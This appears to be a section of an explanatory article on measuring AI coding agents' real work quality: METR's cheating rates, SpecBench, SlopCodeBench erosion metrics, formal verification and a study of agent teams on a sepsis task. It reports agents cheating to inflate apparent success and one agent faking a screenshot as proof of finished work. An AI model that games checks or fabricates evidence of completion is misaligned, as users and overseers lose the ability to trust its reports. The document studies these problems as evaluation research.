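METR found that cheating also inflates apparent success. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours involved cheating. The finding comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR already corrects its published time horizons for such cheating.

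Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts an incident from METR's collection in which an agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and offered it as proof that the work was finished. This closely resembles Luu's video.

The 16% and the 13.8% have different denominators. METR's figure is a share of apparent successes, while the SWE-Marathon figure is a share of all runs, including failed ones.

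*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by comparing test results instead of judging the agent's conduct. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and its hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps between the two. Such a gap shows that the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but it doesn't prove reward hacking, because an agent that honestly overlooked how two features interact would also produce one.

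### Code that becomes harder to extend

Code can pass every test and still be so tangled that the next change is slow and risky. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by making agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and each checkpoint adds a requirement. At every checkpoint, the agent gets the new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

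One problem asks for a program that searches code. The first version handles only Python files, and later versions add support for JavaScript and C++, then structure-based search, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent has to rewrite much of its first version later if it wrote Python-specific logic throughout instead of keeping the language-specific parts separate.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They first give every function a mass:

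mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each additional decision raises it. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each, so erosion is 200 / (200 + 4 × 25), or 0.67.

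That is almost exactly the average for the agents' programs (0.68), while 473 open-source Python projects averaged 0.34. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the open-source projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the open-source projects. The averages are only roughly comparable, since the agents wrote small new programs and many of the open-source projects are large and mature. The agents also had to change their code to meet a new requirement at every checkpoint, which an ordinary commit may not involve.

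In one problem, Opus 4.7 extended the program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model wrote seven nearly identical pairs of branches to handle seven command-line options, when one shared helper function would have been enough. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski describes this as a habit of copying and patching code instead of reorganising it.

None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole problem. The next table adds newer models from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. Core tests cover only what the specification states or shows outright.

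| Model and effort | Checkpoints solved | Core tests passed at | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

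GPT-6 Astra solved only three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5. At higher effort, Opus 5.5 wrote much cleaner code but cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The scores are low partly because of decay and partly because agents often miss unusual cases that the hidden tests cover. A fault from the second checkpoint can then spoil all the later ones.

Telling agents to write cleaner code helps at the start. When instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Of the three models tested this way, only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with.

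Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, also assesses code quality as well as whether the code works. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 passed the behavioural tests on 56.8% of tasks, but passed them and met the quality standards on only 15.9%. Fable 5 passed the tests on fewer tasks (46.5%) but did both on more (29.1%).

### What mechanical checks can settle

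A user doesn't have to trust the agent's report if a program can decide whether the work is right. The strictest such method is formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs that someone tried, a proof can cover every input the statement includes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

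Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, as described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

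These proofs answer Gorman's objection for the properties they cover, because the checker rejects a failed proof and the agent can't fail silently. But the properties are narrow. For example, the proofs for one library show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs could still give wrong answers, and the guarantee doesn't extend to larger inputs. Someone also has to state the right property, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a useless one. A proof of memory safety also doesn't show that the code is easy to extend.

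Most software has no such proofs, so developers rely on weaker mechanical checks. Luu favours randomised testing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and looks for failures. He used to work at a chip company that ran these tests on about 1,000 machines for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company had almost no handwritten tests and did not review code by default. He says a workflow built on heavy testing gave better quality than any review-based workflow he has seen. This experience comes from hardware, where the company could justify unusually heavy spending on tests.

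METR and Epoch AI found models weak at work such as choosing a research question, and there may be no mechanical way to check such work.

### Why teams of agents check less

A check also helps only if an agent runs it on the finished system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams did this less often than one agent working alone. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not talk to each other.

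In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both goals on the test data. Of the 100 patients in that data, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost is at least $1,445. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught.

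With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

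Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder responsible for one part may never run the whole program on real data. If it notices missed cases, it may treat them as someone else's problem.

To test this, a language model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers then calculated each set-up's advantage over the plain team, before and after accounting for these three behaviours. If the behaviours explain the advantage, accounting for them should shrink it.

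| Set-up in the sepsis task | Advantage over the plain team, in points | After accounting for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. It seems to have helped by making agents' decisions more cautious; it did not make them test more. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety.

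The explanation is less certain than the gap. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could exaggerate the link between behaviours and outcomes, although it had to quote evidence from the records. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Claude models. A lower safety score in these tasks reflects a different balance between two conflicting goals rather than a bug.

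Still, ordinary bugs could go unnoticed in the same way if no agent tests the assembled program. The agents that built Carlini's compiler had no lead agent and relied on his automatic tests of the whole compiler.
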